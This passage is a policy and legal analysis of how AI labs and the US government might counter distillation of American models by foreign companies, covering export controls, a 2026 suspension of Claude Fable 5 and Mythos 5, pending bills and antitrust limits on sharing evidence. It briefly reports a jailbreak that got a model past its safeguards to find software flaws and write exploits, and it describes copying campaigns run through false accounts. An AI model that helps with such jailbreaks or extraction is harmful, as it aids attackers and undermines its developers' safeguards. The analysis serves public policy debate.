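The labs could reduce these harms by requiring evidence of what a customer did. Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* criticizes a proposed federal law for relying heavily on violations of companies' terms of service, because they vary, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. That standard would spare the American company comparing Claude with Kimi under its own name. Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. The labs could let researchers register large experiments in advance, so that staff would recognize them if they were flagged.

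The labs could also require evidence from two of them before any lab closes an account. Each warning should then state which lab observed the conduct, when, and how confident that lab is, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice.

Customers would be best protected if each lab decided separately whether to block them, which would also lower the labs' risk of violating boycott law. Lab A would send its evidence without recommending a block, and Labs B and C would each investigate and record their own reasons for what they decide.

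A customer can't contest an account closure without knowing the reason. Labs have good reason to hide how they detect copying, but they can tell a customer whether the problem is ownership, location, false identity or suspected distillation. A customer who is copying a model learns little from this, since the closure already shows that the lab suspects something. Labs should also disclose whether another lab's warning contributed, so that the customer can trace any mistake to its source.

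Appeals need a reviewer who does not work for a competitor of the customer, especially when the customer builds AI models. They also need a deadline, because a small software firm may not survive three months without its main tool. Copyists with thousands of false accounts could overwhelm the process, so the labs would have to verify who is appealing. Verification is easy for an established company but harder for someone who was excluded because of their passport. When an appeal succeeds, the lab must send the correction to everyone who received its warning.

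American law already requires much of this for credit reports. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a report must say so. The person can dispute errors, the reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and most negative entries expire after seven years. Warnings about AI accounts should expire much sooner, because a proxy server's address may pass to an honest business within weeks and a start-up can buy out its Chinese investors. The labs could delete addresses after 30 days and company names after a year, unless someone supplied new evidence.

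## Export controls and a government list of offenders

If the government forbids a sale, each AI developer has to refuse it, whether or not its competitors have promised to do the same. A government list of offenders could therefore replace the developers' shared blocklist, and developers would no longer judge their rivals. But officials can name the wrong target or act for political reasons. Their first attempt to control access to American models cut off every customer of those models.

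### What export rules require of AI developers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which require licenses for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export," to that person's home country.

The rules are strictest for advanced AI chips. A seller needs a license to supply them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is in Malaysia, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and Macau also requires buyers there to check their own customers, including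 those who use the chips remotely.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other companies' data centers abroad. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sellers now need licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. An AI developer that rents out computing power abroad therefore has to know who owns its customers. The rule could also slow copying, because a company that copies a model needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

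The regulations apply much less to models. The Biden administration planned a control on the weights of advanced models, but BIS dropped it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A customer who prompts Claude receives an answer but not the weights or source code, so on the usual reading Anthropic has exported nothing. The labs' bans on customers in China are therefore largely company policy.

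BIS can restrict one company without changing the general rules. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export.

### The 18 days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a license. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

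Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality in real time. It shut both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the real concern to be a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

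In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review license applications, had not reviewed the order, and Kessler maintained that they did not need to. House members had already asked, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether Commerce had skipped interagency review and public notice that the law required.

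*Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could use distillation to defend the order, although Lutnick did not base the order on it. The deemed-export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology. Commerce could argue that giving a foreigner access to a model releases it, because a copyist can rebuild the model's abilities from its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release of the model just because they can be used for distillation.

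Legion Legaltech, which sued on June 23 over the order, also disputes that access is a release. If access to a model is an export, the government can order every lab to refuse a Chinese company by adding that company to the Entity List. Otherwise, each lab can keep answering the company's prompts even after it is listed.

Businesses that had built Fable into their software lost access without warning, even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated workflows for anything that still called the two models. They could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, but some would first have to check what they had promised their customers.

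Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

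The shutdown also bears on the dispute over Kimi K3. K3 launched five weeks after Fable, but outsiders could use Fable for only about three days in June and two weeks in July during that time. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks to harvest Fable's answers, which makes it less likely that they contributed much to K3.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The June order restricted access to particular models, whoever the foreign user was. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would instead act against companies that copy models. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, 2026. It has four main parts:

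1. **Assessment.** Within 180 days, the government decides which foreign companies have carried out "model extraction attacks" on American closed-weight models and which have sold fraudulent access to them. It also examines their methods, any help from foreign governments, and the harm.
2. **Public list.** The government publishes the names of those it finds to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year.
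3. **Entity List.** Within 210 days, a committee of several departments votes on whether to add attackers and sellers of fraudulent access, along with affiliates linked to them by ownership of at least 50 percent.
4. **Sanctions.** The President may freeze these companies' property and forbid Americans to deal with them.

Only sanctions would clearly force the labs to refuse a copyist's prompts. Placing the copyist on the Entity List would cut it off from American chips, but would stop its access to models only if that access counts as an export. The public list would not forbid any sale. If the labs agreed to refuse everyone on it, they would have better evidence than if they had made their own list, but they would still be conducting a group boycott.

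The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines an attack broadly. Under the bill, a company attacks a model if, without permission, it extracts the model's capabilities to build or improve another model, and in doing so evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks a term that forbids such training. Officials may infer the company's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its prompts.

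The bill applies to any foreign attacker, not just Chinese and Russian companies, so a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers under its own name could qualify. The Collaboration Act, by comparison, protects work against distillation only when a covered nation is responsible.

The provision on Entity List votes has the opposite problem. As introduced, it seems to cover only attacks that occur after the government finishes its first assessment. Read literally, it would exclude every campaign the labs have reported so far.

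The assessment could be useful even if no sanctions followed. Just Security notes that it would examine how much each Chinese lab's development depends on distillation, which company disclosures have not established. *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, argues that the penalties will make copying unprofitable. Maldonado doubts this in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* and warns that state-backed labs may treat the penalties as a cost of doing business. The effect probably depends on the company. Alibaba sells cloud services worldwide and has much more to lose from sanctions than a lab whose customers are nearly all in China.

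The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a session on H.R. 8283 on April 22 and then approved it 43–0, after moving most of the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department. The bill has not become law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July report that the Office of Sen. Banks republished, named three other China bills for the Senate's version but did not mention H.R. 8283.

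### What critics would change

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports H.R. 8283 but wants it to address antitrust and privacy law. The bill would let labs report attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it would not protect them when they share evidence with each other. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), IAPS proposes that the government first investigate which laws obstruct sharing and then recommend changes that preserve competition. This is more cautious than enacting an exemption immediately, and it would show how much of the obstruction comes from antitrust law.

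IAPS also wants to let departments share the labs' reports with one another and to bar federal agencies from using copyists' models. Its most questionable proposal is to have Congress declare that identified attackers have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. The declaration would help the government impose sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law. But Maldonado points out that a model's answers are not trade secrets, so Congress would be declaring something the labs would struggle to prove in court.

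Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, is more worried about wrong accusations. The government would probably draw up its public list from AI companies' disclosures, without independent verification. Maldonado would require the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name, even when the sources are secret. That would let an accused company answer the main points and discourage officials from repeating what a lab told them.

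Maldonado also asks the government to explain its own practices. The Defense Department wants AI models without usage restrictions that limit lawful military work, but commercial models refuse up to 98 percent of some kinds of military queries, so the department has a reason to use training to get around those refusals. Maldonado considers distillation of models the department has lawfully bought quite different from fraud, but wants Congress to write that distinction into law.

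The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill from October 2026, would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that NIST would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that supports open models. It would then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks. A technical definition could avoid H.R. 8283's reliance on each company's terms of service.

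The bill would also treat any organization as an "entity of concern" if it is headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or directed by a company there. NIST's director could designate others by name. This is an odd power for an agency that mainly works on measurement and standards, since finding out who controls a set of accounts requires investigators and intelligence. Labs that jointly refused to serve the designated companies would still need an antitrust defense, because the guidance they were following would be voluntary.

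### Should the labs or the government name the target?

Government designation would be fairer than designation by the labs, because officials do not gain market share when a Chinese competitor loses access. It could also be more accurate, because intelligence agencies can learn who is behind an account that a lab sees only as an address and a payment card. A government list would contain perhaps dozens of companies rather than thousands of accounts, so officials could examine each case closely.

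But the government gets much of its evidence from the labs, and it also makes mistakes. The September 8 advisory listed two models that were released after the period in which DeepSeek had supposedly distilled them. Unless officials check the labs' evidence independently, a government designation only makes a lab's accusation look more authoritative.

The labs could also lobby the government for a result they may not arrange among themselves. Since the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, competitors have generally been free to petition the government together for action that hurts a rival. Labs A, B and C could jointly ask Commerce to list a low-priced competitor, and antitrust law would probably not stop them even if their motive was commercial. Requiring officials to publish the evidence would therefore protect competition as well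 as the accused company.

The government's speed has varied widely. Commerce restricted Fable three days after its release. But as of July 2026, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. During that gap, Anthropic published its evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and accused Alibaba. Even a prompt listing would come too late to stop a campaign whose operators replace accounts within hours, so the labs would still have to find and close the accounts.

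Just Security favors discretionary sanctions because the President can offer to withhold them if Chinese labs stop copying. But a President could misuse that discretion politically, by sparing a guilty company in return for an unrelated trade concession or by listing an innocent one to put pressure on Beijing. Mandatory sanctions would prevent a President from sparing guilty companies, but they would also remove the bargaining power that Just Security values.

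American labs also face pressure. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for releasing new models. A lab that fears another shutdown may refuse customers whom officials merely dislike. Without a formal designation, those customers would have nothing to appeal.

A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the committee that decides must be unanimous to remove a company and needs only a majority to add one. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The H.R. 8283 provision that creates the public list does not give companies notice or a chance to reply. An excluded customer may have less recourse against a government listing than against a private boycott, because a company that proves an unlawful boycott can recover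 triple its losses from the labs, while a wrongly listed company will usually get no money from the government.

The two designs would work best on different targets, so the government could name companies after a careful public process while each lab separately closed the false accounts it found. Congress would need to require notice, a summary of the evidence and a deadline for appeals, because existing export rules do not guarantee them.

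### When joint compliance becomes a boycott

Export rules leave many practical questions open for the labs, such as what counts as "significant" computing power or how to trace a buyer's parent company. Competing labs can work on these together as long as each decides independently whom to serve.

| Joint step | Who decides about the customer | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare interpretations of a rule | Each lab | Low |
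| Share general red flags, such as a buyer that hides its parent company | Each lab | Low |
| Hire the same contractor to check ownership | Each lab, if the contractor reports only facts | Low to medium |
| Agree to refuse anyone the contractor cannot verify | The labs together | High |
| Agree on a stricter ownership limit than the law sets | The labs together | High |

Suppose a rule forbids sales to any company in which a listed Chinese firm owns 50 percent or more, and such a firm owns 30 percent of the Singapore reseller. All three labs may lawfully sell to the reseller. Lab A worries about errors in ownership records and adopts a limit of 25 percent. If B and C promise to use the same limit, the reseller loses all its suppliers because of the labs' agreement, and the labs cannot cite the rule as the reason.

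Labs can also go further than the law requires when they carry out an order. If Lutnick had sent his June letter to all three labs, each could have shut off its models for everyone until it could check customers' nationality. But if the labs had agreed to stay shut until all were ready, the first lab with a working check would have had to turn away American customers it could lawfully serve. The labs could have developed the check together and still competed to restore access.

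### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets competitors make such agreements under government supervision. The President or a delegated official can bring them together when conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies that made and distributed medical supplies.

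The labs could not start the process themselves. The responsible official would first need the Attorney General's approval to consult them, and would then work out the terms with them at recorded meetings. Before the agreement took effect, the official would have to certify that it was necessary, and the Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, would have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The agreement could run for five years, and DOJ and the FTC would monitor it.

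In return, the labs would get a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, including private ones. They would have to prove that they had followed the agreement and the government's rules, and the defense would apply only if the government had actively supervised the arrangement. A plaintiff could defeat the defense by showing that a lab had acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. This would be easier for the labs than the Collaboration Act, which would require them to prove their own good faith.

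An agreement to exchange threat indicators could probably meet the Attorney General's test. A joint refusal to serve the Singapore reseller would be much harder to approve, because the labs would have to explain why sharing evidence and deciding separately was not enough. They might be able to justify a joint refusal to serve a cloud company or routing service that kept serving a proven copyist for the revenue.

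Section 708 is slow and depends on the administration's willingness to use it. The pandemic agreement took about three months to get from its first public meeting in May 2020 to its start in August, even though nobody disputed the emergency. A later administration could also end an agreement that the labs rely on.

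## The 2015 cybersecurity sharing law as a model

Companies that wanted to warn each other about cyberattacks once had the same worry about antitrust law that AI developers have now. The government first reassured them with a policy statement. Twenty months later Congress gave them an antitrust exemption, which protects the exchange of technical evidence but not boycotts. The exemption may already cover AI developers who share evidence of some copying campaigns.

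### Why a policy statement was not enough

On April 10, 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission declared in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They would judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, considering the companies' purpose, the kind of information, and the likely effect on competition. Companies fighting malware typically exchange information such as a file's digital fingerprint or the network address behind an attack. The agencies saw little danger to competition because rivals can't use this information to coordinate prices.

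DOJ had reviewed such an exchange only once. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed that energy companies share information about vulnerabilities and possibly live attacks. DOJ did not object, because the plan ruled out discussion of prices, purchasing and future products. In *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, DOJ's antitrust chief called the legality of properly designed sharing "an antitrust no-brainer".

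Companies still wanted a law. The agencies had described their analysis as "intensely fact-driven", so a cautious lawyer would still examine each exchange. The law firm Venable noted in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement created no safe harbor, which was a main reason companies supported legislation. Braverman pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement also didn't reduce liability under privacy laws. Private plaintiffs could still sue.

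The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), a report on an early version of the bill, describes a wider fear of litigation that made some companies hesitate even to monitor their own networks for attacks. Congress therefore addressed antitrust, privacy and other liability together in the cybersecurity sharing law, which took effect on December 18, 2015. AI developers face a similar mix of laws and may need an equally broad solution.

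### What companies may share

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) sets out the two kinds of material the law covers. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as details of a software flaw, a way around a security control, or what an attacker stole. A "defensive measure" is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter. Companies may share either only for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system or the information on it from a threat or vulnerability.

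The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share cyber threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides privacy statutes as well as antitrust law. However, the definition of an indicator ends with a catch-all for other features of a threat, which applies only if no other law prohibits disclosing them. A lab that relied on the catch-all to share a customer's payment details might still have to satisfy the Stored Communications Act.

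The antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another prevent, investigate or reduce a threat. It applies to federal antitrust law and to state antitrust law that is consistent with federal law. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*, requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit over network monitoring that complies with the law, and it similarly protects sharing. Early dismissal would save a lab much of the cost of a lawsuit. The Collaboration Act, which borrows from the 2015 law, would instead require labs to prove their good faith.

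Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so. In the running example, Lab A could send B and C the false name on a copyist's account but would have to delete the names of the reseller's honest translators. Information that companies give the government under the law is also exempt from public-records requests, which would address one of Meserole's concerns about volunteering information.

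Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the law does not override contracts, so it would not release cloud companies from their confidentiality promises to customers. Under the same section, the law does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotting, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans. The Senate committee did not want to protect anticompetitive behavior "under the guise of cybersecurity".

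Suppose Lab A finds 300 of the Singapore reseller's accounts copying its model, and suppose the copying counts as a cybersecurity threat. The labs' next steps would fall on different sides of the law:

| What the labs do | Does the 2015 law's antitrust exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Exchange hashed prompts and proxy server addresses | Yes |
| Share software that detects the copying | Yes |
| Lend an engineer to help Lab B investigate | Yes |
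| Exchange full lists of their resellers | No |
| Reveal the reseller's discount | No |
| Agree that none of them will serve the reseller | No |

Where the exemption does not apply, ordinary antitrust law does, including any defenses it gives the labs. The limits of the exemption are hardest to determine for blocking rules. Lab A can give B and C a filter that blocks the 300 accounts, because a filter is a defensive measure. If B and C promise Lab A to use it, the reseller can argue that the promise is a boycott. The law does not define "boycotting", so the labs could reply that they agreed only to close accounts used for fraud.

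The 2015 law also might not cover altering the answers given to suspected copyists, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. It does not allow defensive measures that substantially harm another company's system or data. Vaguer answers would probably be acceptable, but answers designed to ruin the copyist's model might not be.

### Whether the law covers distillation

All these protections depend on whether distillation is a "cybersecurity threat". Congress originally defined the term in 6 U.S.C. 1501 and in 2022 moved the definition to 6 U.S.C. 650, keeping the wording found in the U.S. Code (2020). Someone's use of a computer system is a threat if it "may result in an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity (being unaltered) of that system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and "any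 action that solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licensing agreement.

The servers that run a model are an information system, so the law can apply to AI without mentioning it. Distillation is harder to cover because the copier collects answers of the kind the lab routinely sells to other customers, without disrupting the servers or taking the model's weights.

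**Stolen credentials.** Suppose a copyist steals a Texas software firm's access key and uses it to send Claude a million prompts. This is almost certainly a cybersecurity threat under the 2015 law, because the thief has no right to use the account and may be able to read information the firm has stored there. The labs could share the thief's network addresses and methods, regardless of why the thief wanted the answers.

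Most of the campaigns that the labs have reported used false accounts, which the law covers less clearly. The labs can argue that a copyist who lies to get past identity and location checks gains unauthorized access to information that the lab refused to give it. The copyist has also broken the terms of service, but the Senate committee explained that such conduct still counts as a cybersecurity threat if it meets the rest of the definition, because it is then not "solely" a breach.

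A blocked reseller would argue that ordinary answers are not confidential, since anyone else can buy them. That argument is much weaker when the copyist extracts reasoning that the lab hides from every customer. The July activity that OpenAI linked to Moonshot therefore fits the definition better than a campaign that collected only ordinary answers.

Suppose a French start-up opens an account in its own name, pays its bills, and breaks the terms by training a competing model on Claude's answers. If it bought a consumer subscription, the law's exclusion for violations of consumer terms applies directly. If it signed a business contract, the lab could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. But the lab would still have to show an unauthorized effort to harm the system or its information, and the start-up had permission to send its prompts. Heavy use would not change this, because the committee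 meant to exclude authorized activity such as "extensive use of bandwidth".

SenseTime's purchases of transcripts would be even harder to fit into the definition, since the people whose exchanges it bought were ordinary users.

A lab often can't tell at first which of these situations it faces. Lab A could share the evidence immediately and later learn that the 2015 law didn't apply, but if it waits until it is sure, the copying may already be finished.

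Experts disagree about which AI risks the law covers. Just Security describes it as a traditional cybersecurity law that does not cover the current risks from AI. That is right for a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, but it seems too broad for copying through stolen credentials. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still add definitions for "things like distillation attacks". FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) also proposes amending the law to cover AI companies explicitly.

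Congress could add a sentence making it a cybersecurity threat to use false identities, or evade access controls, to collect a model's answers for training. The labs could then share evidence of false accounts with much more confidence, and the existing limits on boycotts and price information would still apply. The amendment would fit better in section 1501 than in section 650, because the definitions in section 650 also govern other CISA programs.

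### How well the law has worked

Recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). But Congress designed the reviews to check how federal agencies handle information, so they provide less evidence about exchanges between private companies.

The record on participation is weaker. CISA runs a voluntary program, Automated Indicator Sharing, that sends indicators directly between participants' computers. Most indicators come from government agencies, though companies can also submit them. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the program fell 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped supplying data. A 2020 review found that many indicators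 lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

AI developers could easily repeat this mistake by exchanging bare lists of proxy addresses. A useful warning would also describe the prompts, the timing and the reasons for suspicion. Engineers would need time to prepare such warnings, and legal protection alone does not provide it.

The Congressional Research Service reports no case of companies using the antitrust exemption as cover for a cartel, though it did not set out to look for one. Even if no company had done so, that would be weak evidence that a broader exemption is safe, because the 2015 law does not protect the agreements that would harm customers most.

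The law's recent lapses were a rough test of whether companies need it. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for healthcare organizations, said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on its members' sharing, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Daniel also saw little change during a year of short extensions, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

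These accounts suggest that much of the sharing was lawful anyway, as the antitrust agencies had said in 2014. But the lapses were short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively. Health-ISAC's members also had years of practice. AI developers are still working out how to exchange evidence of distillation, so they are more like Daniel's newcomers than like the hospitals, and legal certainty might matter more to them.

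### Lapses and current status

Congress wrote the law to expire on September 30, 2025, almost ten years after enacting it, and then let it lapse for six weeks. On November 12, the bill that reopened the federal government revived it through January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left a longer renewal out of the annual defense bill in December. The law lapsed again for a few days at the end of January.

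President Trump signed another renewal on February 3. It ran through September 30, 2026, and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Congress changed only the date and did not use the renewal to add distillation to the law's definitions. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to December 11, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

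As of December 5, 2026, the law has six days left. The House version of the new defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to accept the House's extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). They argued that AI lets attackers exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to act without legal delays.

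The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul will support a long-term renewal only if Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The disagreement is not about antitrust. Daniel suggests a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to update the law for AI.

If Congress misses the December deadline, evidence companies have already shared under the law will keep its protection. Labs that share new evidence after that date will have to rely on ordinary antitrust and privacy law, or hope that Congress again makes the renewal retroactive.

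## The 2026 bill to exempt AI security cooperation from antitrust law

The Collaboration Act would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies: exchanging information and assistance about AI security risks, and agreeing to delay or limit AI. The bill rules out boycotts for the exchanges but not for the agreements, which carry far more antitrust risk today.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led the House version.

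### The six covered risks

Cooperation qualifies only if it concerns a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for one of six things to happen:

1. Theft or hostile use: a covered nation, or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. Weapons: AI substantially helps someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
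3. Infrastructure: AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security, public health or safety.
4. Loss of oversight: AI substantially reduces the ability of developers, users or officials to monitor it, restrict it or shut it down.
5. Self-improvement: AI improves AI with little human help, creating a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
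6. Unauthorized access: someone exploits a weakness to reach or use AI without permission, and this either creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above or serves a covered nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs.

The theft clause may not cover private Chinese labs. Moonshot is a private company, so American labs would have to show that the Chinese government controls or directs it. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI concluded only that Beijing probably knew about the copying. CNAS (2026) avoids this problem by defining adversarial distillation to include copying for any entity under a foreign adversary's "jurisdiction or direction", since every company in China is under Chinese jurisdiction.

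The unauthorized-access clause would cover more of these cases. It applies to access "for the benefit of" a covered nation, and the labs could argue that a stronger Chinese AI industry benefits China. Under this clause they would not have to show a significant threat to national security, so it could cover a Chinese lab that copied only translation skills, even though the harm would be mostly commercial.

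Unauthorized access by anyone also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other five harms. Such access could come from an American or French company, so the bill's protection for work against distillation extends beyond the foreign adversaries covered by the theft clause.

The bill defines unauthorized access to include "systematic querying" designed to distill a model, but it does not define "unauthorized". The labs' terms of service would presumably determine what counts. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged the Chinese campaigns to be a breach of those terms. The 2015 cyber sharing law excludes conduct that merely violates consumer terms, but the Collaboration Act has no such exclusion, so a lab could widen the exemption by rewriting its contracts.

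### The sharing clause and the limits clause

The sharing clause protects two or more "non-Federal entities" that exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. The bill takes this term from the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 1501*, where it includes any private company or state agency but not a "foreign power". Cloud companies, routing services and most private foreign developers could therefore take part. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff.

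The clause covers any information "relating to" a covered risk, whereas the 2015 law protects only defined threat indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code restricts the 2015 exemption for price and cost information, customer lists, and competitive plans, but the Collaboration Act keeps only the restriction on price and cost information. There may be practical reasons for dropping the other two, because a warning about model copying often has to name a customer, and labs can't plan a joint delay without discussing release dates. But Lab A could also send B and C its full list of resellers and argue that it did so only for security.

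The limits clause protects agreements to reduce covered risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. The companies must first send the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin a joint delay the same day they send notice. They could also continue the delay indefinitely, because the bill sets no maximum length.

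The exemption covers federal antitrust law and state antitrust law that doesn't conflict with it. It does not change privacy law.

### What the labs would have to prove

If a customer sued a lab, the lab would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for an "exclusive purpose". Each lab would have to prove this about its own conduct, so a court could excuse some labs but not others.

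"Exclusive" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. An action qualifies if no more than "an insubstantial part" of it serves another purpose, though the bill sets no percentage. Federal tax rules for charities use similar wording, and courts have applied such tests strictly. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that a group that warned the public about fraud did not qualify for a tax exemption for organizations with exclusively educational purposes, because it also aimed to make honest business more profitable. Labs that fight copying have a similar mix of public and commercial aims.

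The test is easiest to apply when an action has separate parts. If Lab A sends Lab B forty pages of technical evidence and one page about what a customer buys, a judge can decide whether the page about the customer is insubstantial. A joint refusal to serve a competitor is harder because the same act reduces copying and weakens a rival, so a judge would have to decide which motive mattered.

Banks, one of the sponsors, said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill "helps ensure we maintain our competitive edge". A lab accused of protecting its market share could reply that keeping American companies ahead is the security purpose Congress had in mind. If courts accepted that reply, the exclusive-purpose test would exclude very little.

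A company that receives information must also use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill doesn't describe these controls. A sensible lab would keep the information within its security team and record who opens it. If Lab B's sales team used a warning to win over the Singapore reseller's customers, B would lose its protection, but Lab A, which sent the warning in good faith, would apparently keep its own.

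### Secret notices and limited injunctions

DOJ could use a notice about a joint limit only to decide whether to seek an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct). Read literally, this restriction would prevent DOJ from using the notice in a criminal case. The bill would also exempt notices from public-records requests and require the government to withhold them from the public.

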